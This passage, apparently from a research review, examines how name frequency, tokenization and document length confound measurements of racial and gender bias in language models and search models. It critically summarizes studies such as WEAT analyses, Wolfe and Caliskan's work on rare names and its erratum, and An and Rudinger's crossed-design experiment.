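P(x, A) is the probability that word x and any word from set A fall within a few words of each other, while P(x) and P(A) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. The bias of x is the difference between its PMI with the female words and its PMI with the male words. P(x) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

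bias(x) = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Here P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a word from A. The formula compares rates, so it should not matter that "he" is more common than "she". The score can also be converted to a ratio of probabilities. In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.316, so it was about 3.73 (e^1.316) times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one.

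When Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues applied this metric to Wikipedia, they found no clear trend with word frequency in either the original or the scrambled text, though words of every frequency leaned slightly male on average.

The main weakness is noise. If x occurs f₁ times near female words and f₂ times near male words, the 95 percent confidence interval for the score is roughly

bias(x) ± 1.96 × √(1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

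Suppose the two sets of gender words are equally common and x occurs four times near each. The estimated ratio is 1, but the interval runs from 0.25 to 4. With 400 occurrences near each, it runs from 0.87 to 1.15. PMI estimates are therefore least precise for the rare names that cause problems in audits. The interval at least shows this imprecision, whereas an embedding gives a rare name a score with no margin of error.

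PMI also misses indirect associations. An embedding can connect a name with "pleasant" because the name occurs near similar words, even if the two never occur together. Caliskan and colleagues preferred embeddings partly for this reason, citing earlier pilot work in which raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues found little loss on their own tasks, where PMI correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in occupations and at 0.78 with the share of women among people with unisex names.

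A more basic limitation for auditors is that PMI measures a text rather than a model, so they can't use it to find out what a language model learned from training data that its developer keeps secret.

### Checks on newer models

No one appears to have used scrambled text to test a bias metric on a current language model, which would require retraining the model from scratch on such text. The closest recent work is on static embeddings. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, used scrambled text to test which geometric features of an embedding depend on context. A word's nearest neighbours spread out in fewer directions in real embeddings than in random ones, and scrambling removed at least 87 percent of this difference. But skip-gram embeddings trained on scrambled text reproduced 91 percent of another feature, the extra overlap between the neighbourhoods of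 nearby words. So frequency can reproduce some kinds of structure and not others, and a researcher can't tell which without testing on scrambled text.

A second approach corrects the embeddings before measuring bias. In many models the embeddings all point in roughly the same direction; in GPT-2, two randomly chosen embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the embeddings so that they varied equally in every direction, then repeated ten standard WEAT tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests that compared White and Black names, and in BERT all three of these tests lost significance.

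That pattern would fit a frequency effect, but the correction removes any dominant direction, whatever it represents, and Ono and colleagues could not identify the cause. They warn against treating the results that disappeared after correction as evidence that models are less biased. Before the correction, GPT-2's embeddings placed weapons closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were. The correction reversed this, which suggests that the uncorrected test could obscure an obvious association as well as produce a false one. The study is new, but the models it tested are old.

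The direction of a frequency effect may also differ between models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) showed that in BERT, cosine similarity between uses of a word falls as the word gets more common.

Other researchers have added frequency to a regression as a control. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether twelve language models associate abstract language with men. Controlling for frequency, length and part of speech left the estimate for single words almost unchanged (−0.092 before, −0.103 after), but cut the estimate for phrases by more than half (from −0.269 to −0.126). The regression added all three controls at once, so frequency may account for only part of the drop.

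*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found signs of a frequency effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. When a prompt asked for the best of something, all ten reward models scored more common words significantly higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, only two still did. When a prompt asked for the worst, the same control raised the number from seven to eight. Frequency and positivity are evidently as hard to separate here as in the tweets.

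WEAT is still used. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to job advertisements with two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, and reported effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper treats these effect sizes as supporting evidence for its behavioural experiments, not as proof of what caused the models' behaviour.

### From association scores to decisions

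The scrambled Wikipedia result does not show that group differences in a modern model's decisions are artifacts as well. WEAT is supposed to measure the associations in a text, so a score that comes from word frequency is an error. A hiring audit measures what a model does to an applicant. If the model gives a résumé a lower score because the name is rare, the applicant still has a lower score. Frequency would then be a cause of the difference, and the auditor could be wrong to attribute it to race.

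Association scores may be a poor guide to decisions even when frequency is not the problem. Abdullah X used rare surnames to rule out rarity as the explanation for the Chilean status associations, and also compared the strength of those associations with the models' decisions about otherwise identical candidates. The correlation across eight models was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, giving elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 for high-status schools and universities than it gave common surnames, but its decisions about candidates with the two kinds of surname differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

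## How does a model represent rare names differently from common ones?

Rare names tend to split into more tokens than common ones, and they appear in fewer sentences of a language model's training data. Both differences affect how the model represents a name, but they occur together so often that researchers have had trouble separating their effects. It is less clear whether either one changes how the model rates a person.

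### Why rare names split

A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so a name that just misses the cut-off splits into pieces, even if it is nearly as frequent as the last string to get its own token. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* gives the example of "Emily", which may be one token, and "Emilee", which may split into "Emi" and "lee".

A model stores one embedding for each token and modifies it layer by layer according to the surrounding text. Every sentence about an Emily in the training text helps shape the stored embedding of "Emily". "Emilee" has no stored embedding of its own because it is split into several tokens. Those tokens also occur in other words, so the model has to recognize the name from their combination.

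In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used the tokenizer's vocabulary cut-off to separate the effect of splitting a word from the effect of its frequency. Words with their own token are generally more common than split words, but strings just above and just below the cut-off are about equally common, so any sudden change at that point should come from the tokenizer. In a model with 57 million parameters, a string at the cut-off had a log-probability of −7.72 if it had its own token and −10.60 if it did not, so having a token made it about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

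Current models are far larger, so the effect may be smaller in them, although it hardly changed between 340 million and 850 million parameters. The effect is also on how likely a model is to write a name, which is different from how the model rates a person with that name. It is most likely to matter in audits where the model has to write a name, such as when it chooses between two candidates.

### How a model reassembles a split name

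A model that receives "Emilee" as two tokens, "Emi" and "lee", can still recognize the name. As text passes through the layers, each token's representation picks up information from the tokens before it, so the last token of a word can represent the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama2-7B forms a representation of the whole word when its tokenizer splits the word into pieces. They copied the representation of a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With representations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64 percent of cases. For 77.4 percent of the words, it succeeded with a representation from at least one layer. The words came from Wikipedia text in general, so the success rate for names may be higher or lower.

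*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how twelve models combine the pieces of a split word. Busigin and Pinter took words that have their own token, split them artificially, and compared the result with the model's representation of the intact word. In Llama2-7B, the combining starts in the second of 32 layers. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. The next step in the same layer combines this signal with the last piece.

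Some splits preserve a word's representation much better than others. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued the text almost as it would have after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. In the fifth of splits that best reproduced the intact word's representation, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the worst fifth.

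Whether a word splits in a helpful place seems to matter more than how many pieces it splits into. The model had mostly reassembled two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6.

However, this method compares each split word with an intact version, so Busigin and Pinter could not test words that are always split, which include many rare names. The artificial splits are also unfamiliar to the model, whereas "Emilee" is almost always split into the same pieces. Real names may therefore be easier for the model to reassemble than these experiments suggest, unless they are so rare that it has had little chance to learn them.

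### Name frequency in four older models

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) compared 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They took racial labels from mortgage records and gender labels from births in 1990, and counted how often each name appeared in copies or reconstructions of the models' training text. The four models are now mainly of historical interest, but later work on names still cites the study.

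The table gives the median counts in C4, the web text used to train T5, and the share of names that are a single token in BERT.

| Group | Number of names | Median count in C4 | Single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 163,014 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 32 | 125,743 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 263 | 66,661 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 30,760 | 32.9% |
| White women | 1,621 | 41,710 | 30.8% |
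| Asian women | 156 | 32,257 | 21.8% |
| Black women | 37 | 16,843 | 8.1% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 13,149 | 12.2% |

White men's names were nearly ten times as frequent as Black women's. Most of that difference is associated with gender, since Black men's names were 7.5 times as frequent as Black women's and almost as frequent as White men's. But the study had only 69 Black names, because it assigned each name to the most common race among people who have it, and few names in the mortgage records belong mostly to Black people. The 8.1 percent for Black women represents three names out of 37.

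Wolfe and Caliskan found that more frequent names were more likely to be single tokens in all four models. Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.835 for BERT, 0.792 for XLNet, 0.772 for GPT-2 and 0.630 for T5.

### Do rare names respond less to context?

Unlike the static embeddings of the previous section, these models give a name a different representation in each sentence. To measure how much it changes, Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained the name "Taylor" and put every other name in its place. "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week", for example. They then calculated each name's self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its representations in different sentences:

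s(w) = [1 / (n² − n)] × (sum of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j)

Here wᵢ is the representation of the name in sentence i, and n is the number of sentences. If the name appears in three sentences and the cosines between pairs of its representations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the self-similarity is their mean, 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the representation points in the same direction in every sentence.

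Rare names had higher self-similarity than common ones in every layer examined, meaning their representations changed less from one sentence to another. The correlation between name frequency and self-similarity ranged from −0.523 in the first layer of T5 to −0.763 in the first layer of XLNet.

This could matter in an audit if the qualifications listed around a name change the model's representation of it less when the name is rare than when it is common. But a model can also use the qualifications without going through its representation of the name, and the study did not test any decisions.

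Splitting may explain part of the pattern. In the BERT layer that best captured word meanings, the average self-similarity was 0.772 for single-token names and 0.840 for split ones. Part of a split name's context is the same in every sentence, since the "lee" in "Emilee" always follows "Emi". That alone could make its representation more stable. Rare names are also the ones that split, so these comparisons can't show how much of the effect comes from the model having seen the name less often.

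### Are rare names less pleasant?

Wolfe and Caliskan also used a version of WEAT to measure how strongly each name was associated with pleasant words. The table gives the correlation between frequency and pleasantness for names from minority groups, measured with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

| Model | 25-word lists | 8-word lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.492 | −0.021 |
| GPT-2 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
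| T5 | 0.020 | 0.229 |
| XLNet | −0.139 | 0.020 |

The abstract reports only the 0.492 result, which suggests that BERT represents rarer minority names as less pleasant. The other list did not show this pattern in BERT, and neither list showed it in GPT-2. If models generally associated rare names with unpleasantness, the pattern should have appeared more consistently.

The p-value reported for this correlation, 10⁻¹⁶⁷, is also too small for the sample. A correlation of 0.492 would need about 2,700 names to produce a value that small, but the dataset has only 920 names from minority groups. The calculation may have included White names too, in which case the result would not be specific to minority names.

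Being common was not always an advantage for a name. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly it was associated with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.553). In GPT-2 this correlation was only 0.065, so the pattern may be specific to certain models.

### The erratum and the overfitting claim

A rare name could have high self-similarity for at least two reasons. The model may have overfitted the name, so that it pushes the name's representation towards the few contexts where it appeared in training, whatever the new sentence is. Or the model may have underfitted the name, learning so little about how context should change the representation that it leaves it close to where it started.

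Wolfe and Caliskan tried to decide between these explanations by comparing each name's representation in later layers with its initial embedding. They reported that the representations of rare names changed more, with correlations of up to 0.702 between a name's frequency and its similarity to the initial embedding. Since the representations of rare names changed a lot between layers but little between sentences, Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted these names.

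Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew the finding about layers. The code had swapped the rows and columns of each table of representations before comparing the tables. Each table should have had one row per sentence, so that the comparison would measure whether sentences with similar representations in one layer also had similar ones in another. After correcting the error, Wolfe found no significant correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its representations across layers.

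The correction removes the paper's reason for preferring overfitting to underfitting as an explanation. The name counts, tokenization results and self-similarity results are unaffected because they did not depend on this calculation. The models may have overfitted rare names, but the study no longer provides good evidence of it. Even the original finding would have been indirect evidence, because the study did not test whether the models did better on their training data than on new data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The abstract of Wolfe and Caliskan's paper in the ACL Anthology still includes the overfitting claim.

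### Names tied to famous people

A name can also appear so often in the training text because of one famous person that a model treats it as a reference to that person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, prompted GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with a first name and recorded which word it predicted next. After "Donald" alone, it gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8 percent. The probability rose to 99.0 percent when the name followed "A new report from CNN says that", and was still 34.1 percent when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

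The number of people with a name does not predict this effect well. Robert ranked third in the 1990 census data, and no continuation of "Robert" alone had a probability above 2.1 percent. Hillary ranked only 788th, but "Clinton" followed it with a probability of 80.9 percent. The effect seems to depend on how many of a name's mentions refer to one person. Hillary may also have a high corpus frequency despite its low population frequency.

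The association affected what the models wrote. Shwartz and colleagues had GPT2-XL complete sentences such as "Donald is a" fifty times for each name, then used another program to score how negative the completions were. Donald scored 0.546, against an average of 0.331 for all names. Alice scored higher, at 0.620, so fame is not the only possible cause.

They also swapped the two names in simple reading questions and counted how often a model's answer changed. One version of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, gave a different answer in 9.8 percent of cases overall and 34.6 percent of those involving Hillary. After training on a different task, with many examples that used names generically, the overall rate was 2.5 percent. Further training may therefore weaken these associations, and current models go through much more of it.

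More frequent names are not necessarily more neutral choices for an audit. The full name can create the same problem, as "John Williams" does in Wilson and Caliskan's résumés. Shwartz and colleagues left the treatment of very uncommon names as an open question.

### Which names have a token in current models

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* provides much better evidence on tokenization than the older study. It checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, against the tokenizers of twelve models, including GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Some models share a tokenizer or treat names identically, so the twelve models produced eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one model, and 4,052 were a single token in all twelve. The number of single-token names per model ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya, a multilingual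 model.

These totals overstate how many names are single tokens in running text, because they count a name if any of eight ways of writing it is a single token. A name in running text usually has a capital letter and follows a space. GPT-5's tokenizer has single tokens for 6,769 names in that form, compared with 13,575 in any of the eight forms. The study found none for DeepSeek, which seems so unlikely that the test may have mishandled that tokenizer.

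For comparisons between groups, the study used 7,469 names shared by at least 100 people and clearly associated with one race and gender. Among White men's names, 64.8 percent were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 35.1 percent for White women, 25.2 percent for Black men and 12.1 percent for Black women. The low figure for Black men suggests that their near-equality with White men in BERT depended on the 32 names in that sample, whereas the new study had 648.

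After adjustment for the number of people with a name and its length in letters, the odds that the name had its own token were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names, and 1.55 times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander names as for White names. The odds for men's names were 3.36 times those for women's names.

But this adjustment used each name's frequency in the population, while tokenizers depend on its frequency in text. If people write about men more than women, men's names will be more frequent in text even when equal numbers of men and women have them. Some names are also surnames or ordinary words, which makes them more frequent in text too. The remaining differences between groups may therefore largely be differences in text frequency, which the study did not measure.

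### Does having a token change how a model describes someone?

*Who Gets a Token* tested whether tokenization affects more than the input by pairing 200 single-token names with 200 names that split into two or three tokens. The names in each pair belonged to the same racial and gender group and were similar in length and population frequency. The study examined Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, using half the pairs to set up its measurements and the other half to test them.

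Each prompt described an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". The study then estimated, from a layer partway through the model, how probable various adjectives were. It gave each adjective a weight and calculated

score = sum of (probability of adjective × weight of adjective)

For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00 and "lacking" a weight of −3.13. If each word had half the probability, the score would be 0.94. For a patient, words such as "worried" and "ill" have positive weights, so a higher score means greater concern.

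The table shows how much higher single-token names scored than names split into multiple tokens, averaged over the three models. It covers the intermediate layer and the output, where the model would select the adjective.

| Type of judgement | Intermediate layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Promise for a fellowship | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Competence for a job | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Concern about a patient | 0.059 | −0.213 |
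| Trustworthiness for a loan | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The paper emphasizes the intermediate results, which favour single-token names in all four settings, but Qwen accounts for over nine tenths of each three-model average. For fellowships, the difference was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral, so the averages describe Qwen much better than the other two models.

For hiring, the difference was reversed in the output, where split names scored higher. An extension to eight models found the same in seven, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. In the eighth, Phi-4, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. This result is more relevant to an auditor, who sees only the output, and it does not support the idea that models generally describe job applicants with split names less favourably.

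The tokenizer also doesn't determine the size or direction of the effect. In one comparison, the base version of Qwen3-4B showed a difference of 1.539 for concern about patients, while the version with further training showed −0.056. The two versions use the same tokenizer, although the study measured them at different layers.

A separate experiment shifted the internal representations of names along a direction associated with favourable or unfavourable adjectives. This changed the models' choices between two candidates in nearly every pair. The result shows that such a shift can affect a decision, but not that the ordinary difference between a whole name and a split one is large enough to do so.

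The study does not claim that splitting causes any of these differences, because it could not measure how often each name occurred in the models' training data. Pairing names with equal numbers of bearers may make this problem hard to avoid. If only one name in a pair has its own token in all three models, the most likely reason is that it occurs more often in text.

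## Do group differences remain when frequency and token count are held fixed?

Group differences remain when token count is held fixed, at least in BERT, where researchers have tested this most directly. It is less certain that they would remain if corpus frequency were also fixed, because most studies that control for name frequency count births rather than occurrences in text. Studies also disagree about whether token count has any effect of its own.

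### Crossing group with token count

A crossed design sorts names by two features at once and includes names for every combination. Here is an example with invented average scores.

| | One token | Two or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 80 | 74 |
| Black names | 77 | 71 |

White names score 3 points higher than other names with the same token count (within each column), and single-token names score 6 points higher than multi-token names from the same group (within each row).

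An audit that ignores token count mixes its effect with that of race. Suppose 60 percent of the audit's White names and 10 percent of its Black names are single tokens. The averages are then 77.6 and 71.6. This 6-point gap is twice the gap between White and Black names with the same token count.

The design can also show whether the racial gap depends on token count. If split Black names scored 65 instead of 71, the gap would be 3 points among single-token names and 9 points among split names. An auditor who used only single-token names would miss the larger gap.

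### A test with 686 names

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, applied this design to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models are now outdated, but the experiment is still the clearest example of the method.

The researchers trained each model to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to choose which of three options best describes Kai. The best answer ("a believing person") would be the same for any other name.

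The BERT experiment used 686 names, divided among 24 combinations of four racial groups, two genders and three token counts (one, two or three). Each combination had 30 names, except for three-token Asian names, of which there were 7 for men and 19 for women.

They then examined which wrong answers fooled the model. They generated wrong answers by altering the correct answers to 50 questions, which gave them about 4.8 million new questions. For a word w and a name n, the success rate is

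SR(w, n) = (number of wrong answers containing w that the model chose) / (number of wrong answers containing w that it was offered)

where every question counted has the name n in it. With the name Nichelle, for example, 5,457 of the wrong answers contained "violent", and the model chose 183 of them. That is a success rate of 3.35 percent, although the paper gives it as 3.28. Repeating the calculation for 736 words gives each name a list of 736 rates, called its success-rate vector. Two names with similar vectors led the model to make similar mistakes.

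If the model treats two groups of names alike, a name's vector should not indicate its group. An and Rudinger tested this with a simple classifier. They averaged three random vectors from each group to find its centre, then assigned every vector to the nearer centre. An accuracy of about 50 percent would mean the groups were indistinguishable.

Small groups can look distinct by chance, so the researchers added a permutation test. They shuffled the names between the two groups 10,000 times, repeated the classification each time, and counted how often a random division gave higher accuracy than the real one.

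For BERT, the classifier's accuracy was close to 100 percent in most comparisons, and random divisions almost never matched it. The classifier perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so token count cannot explain that difference. It also distinguished single-token from three-token names within the same group, such as Black women, where group membership is held fixed. Gender had a less consistent effect. The classifier separated single-token White men's names from single-token White women's names with just over 80 percent accuracy, but it could not distinguish single-token Asian men's names from single-token Asian women's names.

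The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that differences in tokenizers, training methods and training text may be responsible. The samples were also smaller, with only 8 single-token names for Hispanic women and 12 for Black women.

An accuracy near 100 percent shows that the model consistently treats two groups differently, but the difference may still be small, because slight differences add up over 736 words. If success rates varied independently from word to word, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations on every word would be enough for an accuracy above 95 percent, even though the two groups would overlap heavily on any one word. The accuracy also doesn't show which group the model treats worse.

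An and Rudinger then tried to remove the differences by retraining BERT. They replaced the names in the training questions with random names from their groups, so that every combination of race, gender and token count appeared about equally often. This made the training set 16 times larger, but the classifier could still separate the groups. They concluded that BERT had acquired these biases mainly in its original training on general text.

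That is plausible, but a failed correction is indirect evidence of where a bias came from. The retraining taught BERT to give the same correct answer under different names, which may do little to make its wrong answers the same. BERT still got about 40 percent of the standard test questions wrong after retraining, so its wrong answers could still differ by name on many questions.

### Frequency was not held fixed

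The crossed design controlled for token count but not for frequency. An and Rudinger counted how often 608 names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which were part of the training text of BERT and RoBERTa. Single-token names were more frequent on average than split ones, so comparing the two also compares common names with rare ones. Two-token and three-token names had similar frequencies, so frequency is less likely to confound a comparison between them. Among names with the same token count, frequency may also have differed between racial groups.

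Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, varied frequency directly. They used the same three models and the same set of questions, and compared the 200 most common names in US birth records with the 200 least common. One of their measures was agreement, the probability that the model gives the same answer for two names drawn at random from a list. If 180 of 200 names lead to answer (a) and 20 to answer (b), the agreement is

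(180 × 179 + 20 × 19) / (200 × 199) = 0.82

After the models had trained on the task, rare names produced slightly less agreement than common ones. The relative difference was between 1.2 and 2.2 percent and was statistically significant in all three models. It was also significant in two models among men's names alone and in one among women's names alone. Rare names did not significantly reduce accuracy, and men's and women's names did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy.

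But this experiment has the opposite weakness, because the researchers did not fix token count. The least common names included Andrine, Windfield and Navajo, and the researchers note that such names split into two or more tokens. The small loss of agreement could come from rarity, from splitting, or from the other meanings of a word like "Navajo".

One way to change only the token count is to split the same string differently, which leaves its frequency and social associations unchanged. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) does this with text in general. It samples randomly from all possible splits of a string and compares the model's output on these with its output on the usual split.

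Lesci and colleagues made their comparison at the vocabulary cut-off to avoid comparing different splits of the same word. A model is trained on only one split of a word, so an unfamiliar split could affect it more than the usual one does. The researchers did not apply this method to names or to judgements about people.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* tests newer models with matched pairs that vary token count within each racial and gender group, but it does not compare the groups at a fixed token count. In the hiring prompts, the advantage of single-token names in the intermediate layers was 0.101 for Black names and 0.066 for White names. The gap between Black and White names might therefore depend on token count, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the single-token advantage did not carry through to the models' output.

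### 300,000 choices between two names

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* controls for popularity with a regression. Five small open models each made 60,000 choices between two names. Each prompt gave a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone who had just celebrated a 45th birthday, and asked which name fitted best. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in US birth records from the 1980s and 2010s. Half the pairs had names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half had names of different genders from the same decade.

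The regression estimates how the odds of choosing the second name depend on its popularity, racial association, gender and age relative to the first name, while allowing for differences between sentences. Its coefficients are log-odds, so raising e to a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. For example, the popularity coefficient for Phi-3.5-mini is 0.5816, which means the odds are multiplied by e^0.5816, or 1.79.

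The table shows these factors for a difference of one unit. The last column gives the odds of choosing the first name when the other terms in the regression are zero.

| Model | More popular | More White-associated | Odds of choosing the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.79 | 1.20 | 22.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.51 | 1.12 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.31 | 0.98 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.20 | 1.21 | 10.5 |
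| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.03 | 0.94 | 2.5 |

Popularity helped a name in every model, though hardly at all in Llama. White association helped in only three of the five models. The paper states that all the models lean towards White names, but the coefficients for Gemma and Llama are slightly negative. It reports no standard errors, so these two coefficients may not differ from zero.

The paper's text gives larger factors than the table, up to 3.20 for popularity and 1.47 for race. These are the squares of 1.79 and 1.21, because they describe the effect of swapping the two names. Moving the more popular name from first place to second changes the difference in popularity from −1 to +1, which is two units, so the factor applies twice.

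A large factor can still mean a small change in probability. Phi had such a strong bias toward whichever name came first that it chose the second only 4.3 percent of the time, and a factor of 1.79 raises that to 7.5 percent. In Mistral, a smaller factor of 1.51 raises the probability more, from 23 to 31 percent.

Popularity had a clearly larger coefficient than race in Phi, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the two were almost equal. The comparison is rough because the paper does not define one unit of popularity. There is also some doubt about which models were tested, because the description of the experiment lists Llama with 1 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, while the regression results list them with 8 and 9 billion.

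The researchers ranked the names by how often the models chose them and plotted the average token count along the ranking. They saw no clear trend, so they left token count out of the regression. The lack of a trend is weak evidence that token count has no effect, because the 500 most popular names for each gender include few of the rare names that split into many tokens. More popular names should also tend to have fewer tokens, so the preference for popular names should have produced at least a slight trend by itself. Token counts probably varied too little within this list for that trend to appear.

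Birth counts are also an imperfect measure of how often a name appears in a model's training data. Most people with a name that became popular in the 2010s are still children, and they appear in fewer texts than adults do. Two names with the same number of births may therefore have very different corpus frequencies. Four of the five models preferred names from the 1980s, and corpus frequency could explain part of this apparent preference for older names.

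### What a search model's scores reveal

The models in Wilson and Caliskan's audit turned each résumé into a single embedding. A late-interaction search model such as ColBERTv2, which Kong studied, keeps a separate embedding for every token. The score of a document D for a query Q is

S(Q, D) = sum over query tokens i of [ maximum over document tokens j of (qᵢ · dⱼ) ]

For each query token qᵢ, we take its highest similarity to any document token dⱼ, and the score is the sum of these maximum similarities. The embeddings all have norm 1, so the dot product qᵢ · dⱼ is their cosine similarity.

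The score is a sum over the query tokens, so a change in it can be divided exactly among them. In one of Kong's examples, the query was "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the document was a short professional profile. The profile scored 2.724 with the name Jasmine and 2.474 with Neha, about 9 percent less. With Neha, "doctor" contributed 0.011 more and "who" contributed 0.030 less, and other tokens accounted for the rest of the difference.

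Across 55,440 name swaps, the contributions of function words and the question mark changed 1.44 times as much on average as those of "experienced" and the profession. In a subset of the data, the name itself was the best match for function words in under 1 percent of cases. The name seems to have affected their contributions indirectly, by changing how the model represented the rest of the profile.

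This breakdown covers the tokens of the query and does not show whether the name's token count matters, which Kong tested separately. The 60 names belonged to eight groups defined by race and gender, and these groups accounted for 35 percent of the variation between names in the function-word contributions. Sorting the names into eight groups at random would account for about 12 percent. After Kong adjusted for the names' token counts, the groups still accounted for 33 percent. The same adjustment lowered the figure for content words from 27 to 22 percent.

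So token count explained little of the association with group. But the sample was poorly suited to separating token count from group. Of the 60 names, 44 split into more than one token, including 16 of the 18 Black names but only 8 of the 18 White ones. The comparison of Black and White single-token names therefore depended on two Black names.

Kong also predicted each name's effect from the effects of the other 59 names, using the race and gender groups. Race and gender together explained 10.9 percent of the variation in the function-word contributions, gender alone 14.3 percent, and race alone 2.7 percent. Short sequences of letters explained 12.8 percent. Spelling was about as informative as group membership, and since the two are related, the analysis can't show which one the model responds to. It also did not control for frequency.

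Another regression related the size of each score change to the differences between the two names. Swaps between genders changed scores 1.21 times as much as swaps within a gender, and this effect was significant in every version of the analysis. Swaps between races changed scores 1.09 times as much as swaps within a race, but whether this effect was significant depended on the outcome and the method. Differences in token count and frequency had no significant effect. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant effect of token count, but that coefficient was actually the one for frequency, and it was no longer significant after Kong corrected an error in the scoring code.

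These regressions measure how much scores changed, not which names did better. The largest group effect in the study could therefore exist even if neither men nor women had a consistent advantage.

### Why the studies disagree about token count

An and Rudinger found a strong association between token count and BERT's behaviour, but the 300,000 forced choices and Kong's regressions showed no clear effect. Differences in the range of names probably explain part of the disagreement. An and Rudinger chose similar numbers of names with one, two and three tokens, which makes an effect easier to detect. Token count varies much less in a list of very popular names.

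The tests also detect different kinds of effect. A classifier that uses 736 words can detect any consistent difference in behaviour, even if split names attract some wrong answers more often and others less often. The forced choices would show an effect only if the models preferred shorter or longer names on average across all 30 sentences. If a name's token count made the models more likely to choose it in some sentences and less likely in others, the effects could cancel out.

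Differences between models also matter. ColBERTv2 is built on BERT, so the disagreement between Kong's results and those of An and Rudinger must come partly from the task and the way they measured the effect. The models that made the forced choices are newer and had much more training. Even among recent models given identical prompts, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* found effects that differed greatly in size and sometimes in direction.

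The apparent effect of token count in BERT may instead be an effect of frequency, since the single-token names were also more frequent. To separate the two, researchers would need names from each group that are equally frequent in text but differ in token count. They are most likely to find such names near a tokenizer's vocabulary cut-off, and some groups may have too few of them.

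## How does document length change scores and measured bias?

A document's length can raise or lower its score whatever name is on it. A paired audit cancels this effect but not dilution, in which a name has less influence in a long text than in a short one. The same audit could therefore find more bias on short résumés than on long ones.

There is good evidence that length affects scores in search models. The evidence for dilution is weaker, because the main experiment on résumés removed the applicants' qualifications along with the extra text.

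### Short and long documents in search models

In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested search models on 18 datasets and noticed that two of the models, TAS-B and ANCE, retrieved documents of very different lengths. In a collection of COVID-19 research papers, the top ten results had a median length of 10 words with TAS-B and 160 words with ANCE. In a collection of arguments from online debates, the medians were 14 and 89 words.

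These two models differed in several ways, so the researchers trained another pair that differed only in their similarity measure. One used cosine similarity, and the other used the dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The cosine model tended to retrieve shorter documents on every dataset. About 42,000 of the 171,000 COVID-19 papers had a title but no abstract, and the cosine model tended to retrieve these, while the dot-product model mostly retrieved papers with abstracts.

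Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to the magnitude of the embeddings. Longer documents tend to have embeddings with larger magnitudes, which can raise the dot product but do not affect the cosine. In the following example with invented numbers, the query has the embedding (1, 0).

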